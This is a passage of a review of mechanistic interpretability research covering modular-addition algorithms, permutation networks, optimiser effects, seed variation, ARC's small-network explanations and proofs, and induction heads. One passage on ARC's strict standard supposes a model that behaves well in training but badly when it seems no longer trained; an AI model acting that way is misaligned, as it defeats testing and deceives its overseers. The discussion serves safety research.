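The network that Nanda and colleagues explained places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues asked whether networks always learn this algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Of the two networks they examined most closely, the one with ordinary attention seemed to use the known algorithm, which they called the Clock, and the one with constant attention seemed to use a new one, which they called the Pizza.

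The difference is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock face, where neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart. To add 10 and 3:

1. Both algorithms place 10 at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees.
2. The Clock adds the angles. The result is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. Doing this with coordinates requires multiplying the inputs, which attention can do.
3. The Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees. Doubling needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

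All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which pair of opposite "slices" the midpoint is in. With w = 2πk/p as before, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite numbers, so the Pizza cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The network reduces this problem by combining several circles with different spacings. The Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% of the time with three. The Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

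When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They then trained many networks with attention patterns part-way between constant and ordinary. Networks with little ordinary attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with more tended to learn the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once.

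Most of the networks did not fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those algorithms.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each neuron in the networks' first layer follows a wave of one frequency and is active for a group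 of similar answers. Combining a few frequencies leaves only one answer. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves across many seeds, depths and settings, the networks often kept their full accuracy.

Settings still affected how many frequencies the networks learned. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings learned about p/2 frequencies. Adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

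In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one classed as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group's values just before the ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The neurons in the network classed as a Clock were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a Pizza. The same pattern appeared in hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

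They trained the two kinds of transformer with different learning rates and weight decay, which makes the similarity more impressive. But a network that received its two input vectors side by side, rather than added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions instead of a disc. They describe the disc as a flattened version of this surface.

The correction is convincing for the first layer, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs remain. The disagreement is partly about how much two networks can differ and still count as using the same algorithm. A general description such as "combine a few waves" covers all of them, but is less useful for predicting which inputs will be hard for a particular network.

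### Combining permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set to get a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied several others. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that results from applying one after the other.

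They concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with each possible answer. Mathematicians call a suitable set of matrices a representation, and a network can use any of several. The "sign" representation records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that fully identify each reordering.

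Across 50 random seeds, networks most often learned two representations, typically these two. Some learned others or more than two, and the learning order also varied. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which similar training produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which only the general principles stay the same. They found evidence for weak but not strong universality, and warned that studying one network is not enough to understand others.

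Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the simple sign calculation, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, neurons sorted reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all those that put a certain object in a certain position. A neuron's two inputs cancelled out when the combined reordering belonged to its class. Over 99% of neurons in 228 networks sorted reorderings this way to some degree, and most did so almost perfectly.

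If, as this account holds, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, the ReLU should be a handicap because it also turns negative values into zero. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, without retraining, the average loss fell and accuracy reached 100%, which the matrix account does not predict.

However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were incomplete. Each correctly described properties of individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. The researchers proposed a fuller account, in which the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned. To test this account, they used it to build an idealised version of each network, then calculated how far the real network could differ from that version. This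 let them prove a minimum accuracy in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

They proved that 45 of 100 networks trained on the same task were at least 95% accurate. A similar attempt based on cosets alone could not guarantee any accuracy above zero. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests was weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

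Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks, although every network had the properties that the two earlier studies described. Some of the networks they do not claim to understand lacked part of the proposed structure. One group of these also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. An explanation that is correct for a network trained from one seed could therefore be wrong for a network trained from another.

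The seed affects which representation a network learns, but some are much easier to find than others. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. On Wu and colleagues' account, the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser, the update is

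W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η × (Adam's step),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates loses half its size in about 6,900 steps. A large weight therefore lasts only if it keeps lowering the loss.

Weight decay favours mechanisms that work with small weights, which is how it helps to cause grokking. It may also remove mechanisms that a network no longer needs. Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle in their Pizza network had a partner circle, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle were close together. The partners were still visible in the embeddings, but gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the partners formed early to correct the main circles' errors, and that weight decay later made them unimportant. They did not test this. If they are right,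 some of the structure in a finished network is left over from an earlier stage of training.

Weight decay also makes it hard to predict which solution a network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues point out that a representation that looks more complicated may perform better for the same total size of weights. They also observed grokking with dropout, so weight decay is not the only setting that can push a network towards a general solution.

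### Why Adam creates special directions

In theory, the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices around it without changing what the model computes. Yet in trained models, a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic ruled out the rescaling steps and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the large values to the Adam optimiser.

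Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, set out the rule that Adam follows. Adam keeps a running average M of the gradient and a running average V of its square, and then changes each weight by

−η × M / (√V + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Small corrections to the averages matter mainly at the start of training.) Each weight has its own M and V, so Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

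Suppose the first gradient is (3, 1). SGD moves in proportion to (3, 1), but Adam moves both coordinates by almost the same amount. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient lies along a single axis, Adam moves along that axis. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike SGD's. The Anthropic researchers tested this explanation by training a model in which fixed random rotations separated the coordinates of the residual stream from those that Adam used, and the special coordinates disappeared. This is good evidence that an optimiser can leave structure in a model that does not come from the training text.

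### Muon, Adam and SGD

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. A gradient matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each linking an input direction to an output direction with a certain strength. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths equal. If two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, SGD moves four times as far along the stronger one, while Muon moves equally far along both. Neither SGD's step nor Muon's depends on the choice of coordinates, so Muon should not produce special directions in the way Adam does.

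Muon trains models nearly twice as fast as Adam, according to Ruan and colleagues, and developers use it for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies how it affects what networks learn. Theory for simple linear networks predicts that SGD learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, and that a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same rate, in time proportional to √s. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, SGD takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while the simplified Muon takes half as long.

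Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this affects which features dominate by training one image network with SGD and another with Muon on the same handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, whose position also indicated the correct answer. On test images where the digit and the pixel indicated different answers, the SGD network relied more on the digit, while the Muon network relied more on the pixel. However, when the pixel was bright enough to become the stronger feature, Muon did better at recognising digits.

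Other experiments tested whether the networks learned a rule shared by several tasks. In one, a linear network had to translate four items from seven input formats into seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 format combinations. The network trained with SGD also handled the remaining combinations, whereas the one trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new combinations. The Muon-trained network's shared layer also used more directions than the four the task required.

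In another experiment, two-layer transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The transformer trained with SGD predicted sequences with a step of −2 nearly as well as those with a step of 2, while the one trained with Muon predicted them poorly. In the SGD model, one attention head did most of the computation, whereas in the Muon model two heads shared it more evenly. An account of what each head does would therefore differ between the two models, even though they were trained on identical sequences.

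Ruan and colleagues report more favourable results for Muon. They trained image networks with 11 and 22 million parameters using all three optimisers, and GPT-2-style language models with 124 and 354 million parameters using Adam and Muon. They used the same data, training budget and method of searching for good settings for each optimiser. The Muon-trained models were more robust to corrupted images and text, and adapted better to new tasks. Their activations were also spread more evenly over many directions.

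The two studies disagree about how useful Muon's features are, but both suggest that it spreads learning more evenly. If this also holds in production models, a Muon-trained model might need a longer list of features than an Adam-trained one, even with the same data, though neither study tested this. The comparison with SGD is hard to extend to large language models because researchers do not yet know how to train them well with SGD. The comparison between Adam and Muon is more relevant to production models, and most earlier interpretability research used models trained with Adam.

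### Neurons that share jobs by chance

The random seed can affect how readable a network's neurons are. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are more than enough of them for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. At the start of training, random weights make each feature slightly stronger on some neurons than on others. A penalty that favours sparse activity then concentrates each feature on the neuron where it started out strongest. If that is the same neuron for two unrelated features, both may stay there.

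A rough calculation shows how often such overlaps should occur. If each of n features starts out strongest on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1) / 2m.

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features are expected to share a neuron, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Reducing the expected number to below one would take about 5,000 neurons. Training can separate some of these pairs but makes other overlaps permanent. The roles of such a neuron need not be related, unlike those that Cammarata attributes to recursive generalization, and we can't learn anything about the data from their combination. Lecomte and colleagues worked with small networks, so their results do not show how many polysemantic neurons in language models arise this way.

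### Comparing seeds in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They measured how closely the activity of every neuron in one model matched that of every neuron in another over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts across the models. These universal neurons usually responded to something identifiable, such as a particular letter or kind of word.

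This means that a catalogue of one model's neurons would mostly not apply to another model trained with a different seed. Even so, 95% of what the models learned was not necessarily arbitrary. Two models could represent the same feature but divide it differently among their neurons, and a comparison of individual neurons would miss the similarity.

Broader measurements vary much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds for each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to 50 runs. Performance, the linguistic information in the models and the main phases of training were generally consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. Oskin's eight runs were less consistent, since three failed. Models that perform equally well can still work differently inside, as Wen and colleagues' bracket models did.

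The tools researchers use to study models add further randomness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only the autoencoders' seed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that keep only the k most active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

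Training several autoencoders takes far less compute than retraining a language model, so researchers can check whether a feature appears with several seeds before basing an explanation on it. A feature that recurs is less likely to be an artefact of the autoencoder, but researchers still need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

### What survives a new seed

General findings are the most likely to hold when the seed changes. Networks trained on modular addition repeatedly build their answers from waves, and those trained on permutations repeatedly sort them into cosets. Which frequencies or representations they use, how many they learn and which neurons carry them can all change. An explanation of one network can therefore reliably describe a type of mechanism but not the details of another network. Even the general description needs testing on many runs, because there were networks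 that Wu and colleagues could not explain.

Only a production model's developer can test it this way, and doing so would be extremely expensive because every new seed requires another full training run. Comparing models from different companies is no substitute, because their data, architecture, optimiser and size also differ. A developer could more cheaply restart training from a saved checkpoint with the remaining data in a new order. But mechanisms that form early, such as induction heads, would already be in place, so the experiment could not show how another seed would have affected them.

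## Attempts at complete explanation of very small models

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a set of networks that researchers can use to test whether controlling training data, optimisation and size is enough to explain a network completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands networks with up to 32 parameters, but it has failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

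Whether an attempt counts as a failure depends on what an explanation has to achieve. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two earlier contests in which researchers had to recover the rule that generated a small network's training labels. They found the rule for an image network. For a one-layer transformer, they worked out how the network operated but did not find the rule, and Casper accepted this with reservations. ARC's standard requires a number, so it depends less on a judge's opinion.

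### Explanations as estimates

ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for a prediction of a network's accuracy that is deduced from its weights. If a network chooses between ten numbers, 10% is already a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very crude one. ARC judges better estimates in two ways.

The simpler test compares the estimate with random sampling: running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any amount of computation, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how structure can help. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster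 would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

The stricter test, surprise accounting, measures an explanation in bits of surprise. A yes-or-no check with even odds adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the network's actual accuracy. Training can be measured in bits too, because picking one candidate out of 2⁴⁰ takes 40 bits of selection. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. An explanation with a higher total lists some facts as separate coincidences when they must have a common cause.

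Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as the whole, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples does not count as evidence that they are correlated in general.

### The 10-parameter network

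ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a short list of values, h, as their memory. On reading a number x, the network computes

h ← ReLU(Wh + vx),

and after the last number it turns h into a score for each position. The smallest of these networks has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has four weights in W, two in v and four for the scores.

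ARC also wrote a version by hand that never makes a mistake, and this is easier to follow:

1. After reading the first number, x₀, the memory is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)).
2. After reading the second, x₁, it is (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)).
3. The score for the first position is x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is x₀ − x₁.

For the numbers 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

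The trained network's weights have the same signs but less convenient values. The score for its second position minus the score for its first is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are always positive but take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the wedges, one number is always larger than the other, and checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger proves that the network is always right there.

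The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two wedges, where the network would be perfect only if a₀ and a₁ were equal. They agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This small mismatch tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, so it gives wrong answers within a total angle of 1/2,048. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, which makes all directions equally likely. The error rate is therefore about

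1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

The explanation takes about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights takes 10 bits, checking whether each weight in W is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value takes 4, comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four easy wedges takes another 4, and the two near-equalities take 11 each. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so even here the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

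### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works for such a small network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The next network ARC studied has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between its parts to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimates roughly matched sampling for the same amount of computation, but ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding. ARC also used the analysis to write an improved version of the network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

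The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead. Two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, receive almost no input from the others and together keep track of the largest number so far:

- Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, or zero if every number so far was negative.
- Neuron 4 stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't.

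If the sequence begins 3, 5, 4, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3 and 5, while neuron 4 takes the values 3, 2 and 0. Their sum at each step is the current maximum. Three more neurons use these values. One computes the current maximum minus the latest number, and the other two do the same with one recent number left out of the maximum. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC hand-built a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn and reaches 99% accuracy.

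ARC's analysis of the trained network stopped there. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections and are hard to separate. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its design. It also had no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions, which matter more for complicated neurons. ARC therefore had a partial description of the features but no good estimate of the network's accuracy. It said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

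Controlling a network's data, training and size is therefore not enough to explain it fully. Optimisation remains an obstacle because researchers can know exactly how a network was trained without knowing which solution it found. Small size may even have made this network harder to interpret. ARC's own design needs 22 hidden neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so it must combine some of the work that the design keeps separate.

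### Progress since January 2026

Readers of ARC's post soon took up the challenge. One found that the activity of four neurons was close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared. The fit explained about 99% of the variation overall, but only about 95% in some cases. Another found that the network became 100% accurate when every input except the two largest was set to zero, and that ablating almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy. Hilton, who works at ARC, asked whether such an account could be turned into an estimate by deducing the correlations from the network's weights instead of observing them. Later in 2026, he described the progress as "fairly marginal" and thought the challenge was not much closer to being solved.

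ARC has done much better with random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm for estimating the average output of an untrained network with random weights. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers rather than particular inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

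Such a network has about 330,000 weights, more than 700 times as many as the recurrent network that ARC could not explain. A large number of weights therefore does not by itself prevent explanation. Greater width helps, because the activations in a wide random network roughly follow normal distributions, and the algorithm only has to track the most important deviations. Training can make more specific deviations important, and the algorithm would then need extra information about which ones to track.

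The two cases also differ in architecture. The 432-parameter network applies the same 16 neurons ten times in a row, which makes it narrow and deep, and ARC's algorithms do worse as depth increases. According to *ARC progress update*, ARC also still wanted to learn how to estimate the average output of random recurrent networks. ARC then started a public contest, announced in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, to improve its algorithms for random networks. After a warm-up round, ARC increased the depth of the contest's networks from 8 to 32 hidden layers. Hilton reported that the best early entries were mostly variants of ARC's method, combined with learned networks.

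### Proving that a transformer is accurate

A proof is stronger than an estimate because it guarantees a minimum accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such proofs to measure how well a network is understood. Running a network on every possible input always proves its accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. Wu and colleagues used this method to prove their guarantees for networks that combine permutations.

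Gross and colleagues trained one-layer transformers without MLPs, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

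The researchers turned different amounts of this account into proofs. One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, in the worst possible order. Shorter proofs also use the regular way in which attention increases with a number's size, so they can treat many small numbers together. Wherever the account leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst. These are the average results over 151 random seeds:

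| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The first piece of understanding cuts the computation by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduces the computation only sixteenfold and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The account of attention is slightly wrong, and in a worst-case proof that error greatly weakens the guarantee. Guarantees tended to be better for networks that followed the account more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies the philosophy of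 science to interpretability, recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

The same kind of proof worked for all 151 seeds, so random variation between training runs was not the main obstacle on this task. Small unexplained errors were a bigger problem. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one simple pattern approximates their product very well. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately to save computation, each error was small. But the proof had to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

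A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically only to about 0.1 if their signs are random. The researchers knew of no way to show that the errors in their matrices would not reinforce each other, except by multiplying the matrices out, which they had hoped to avoid. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small. One remedy they suggest is to estimate the typical case instead of bounding the worst one, which is close to ARC's approach.

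Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to generate proofs automatically for larger models, using a version of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers at once. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest possible error after the next is

K × ε + (the new error in that layer),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start could grow about a thousandfold. The researchers tried the idea on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, and they could reduce this by training the autoencoder to avoid such overlaps.

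### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC's standard, which rules out generalising from observed behaviour, is stricter than that of most sciences. Doctors can know that a drug works, and roughly how, from experiments on a sample of patients, without deducing its effects from chemistry. Ablation and activation patching provide the same kind of evidence about networks, but ARC's standard excludes it. Researchers confirmed the circle algorithm for modular addition by replacing most of the network's neurons with formulas, but to meet the standard they would still have to use it to deduce an estimate from the weights. Hilton's figure, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models, is less surprising under a standard this strict.

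ARC answers that some sciences do meet the standard. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, its executive director, writes that computational experiments such as simulating billiard balls or counting prime numbers often give surprising results at first. In essentially every case, though, people have eventually understood the results well enough to deduce predictions that approximately match them. By contrast, anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves problems of a certain kind, but nobody can deduce that rate from how the model works. Christiano believes that neural networks differ from those systems only in being much more complex.

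This comparison favours ARC, because deduction works best in mathematics and physics. A trained network may be more like a living organism, whose behaviour nobody deduces from its molecules. The intended use of an explanation provides a better argument for strictness. A model might behave well on every training input but badly on inputs that suggest it is no longer being trained. An explanation confirmed only on samples could miss this for the same reason that ordinary testing does. This is a good reason to require deduction before relying on an explanation for safety, but it does not show that weaker explanations provide no understanding.

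ARC is also more lenient than other researchers about what counts as an explanation. Neyman and colleagues accept that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but someone still has to find it. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

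## Whether findings from small models hold in large ones

Explanations of very small networks help us understand production models only if larger models learn similar mechanisms. Researchers have tested this most directly for in-context learning, arithmetic and the choice of architecture.

### Induction heads in larger models

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Olsson and colleagues then proposed that these heads carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They also suggested that the heads match loosely in large models, so a model can use an earlier sequence of A followed by B to predict what follows a token that only resembles A.

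The paper measures in-context learning by how much prediction improves later in a text, using the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 while the induction heads were forming. It then stayed there for the rest of training, and ended at about the same value in models of very different sizes.

In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this improvement. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, and called the evidence there correlational. Part of their argument was that the measurements changed smoothly with model size, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

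In a narrower sense, in-context learning means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should write "Cairo", which it can't copy because the word is not in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that seem to encode the task itself. Adding their averaged outputs to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples. Some but not all of these heads also behaved like induction heads when given repeated random tokens.

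### Which heads matter for learning from examples

To find out which kind of head matters more, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- The induction score measures how strongly the head attends to the token that induction would predict, in a random sequence that appears twice.
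- The function vector score measures how well the head conveys a task. The researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on one score did not include any of the top 2% on the other. However, heads with a very high score on one usually had a fairly high score on the other, so ablating induction heads might damage learning only because some of them also carry function vectors. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt ran a second set of ablations in which they removed induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, and the reverse.

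In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on few-example tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads did much more harm, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head were about equally important, so studying only that model would have given a misleading picture of the larger ones.

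Olsson and colleagues' measure gave different results. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of a longer text more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Induction heads exist in large models and help them predict text, but the evidence from small models did not justify the broader claim that these heads drive most in-context learning.

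*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* fits this account because the Qwen2.5 models that depended on their induction heads were continuing artificial sequences, not inferring a task such as naming capitals.

### Training with less reward for copying

Induction heads could still matter indirectly, as a stage that models have to pass through. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

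In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the passage. These tokens, 31.7% of the total, remained in the model's input, but training did not reward the model for copying them.

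After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the altered model 13.3%. A control model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%. The drop in copying therefore came from which tokens they left out rather than how many.

The altered model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some prompts happened to include the right answer among their examples, so a model could succeed by copying it. Without those prompts, the altered model did better than the normal one, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability to learn from examples at about the same time, and function vector heads formed in the altered model too.

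This is strong evidence against the idea that learning from examples needs the usual burst of induction heads. The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so learning from examples may still need them. The main result comes from one random seed for each kind of training, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Chen and colleagues may have found a closer link between induction heads and in-context learning partly because their retrained models were small. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that induction heads matter relatively more at that size. Şahin and colleagues' intervention was also narrower, because it removed only the reward for exact copying and left the text unchanged.

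### Numbers on a helix

Small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as waves. Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where most sums are not modular, so it was not obvious that they would do the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

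Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number a approximately as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

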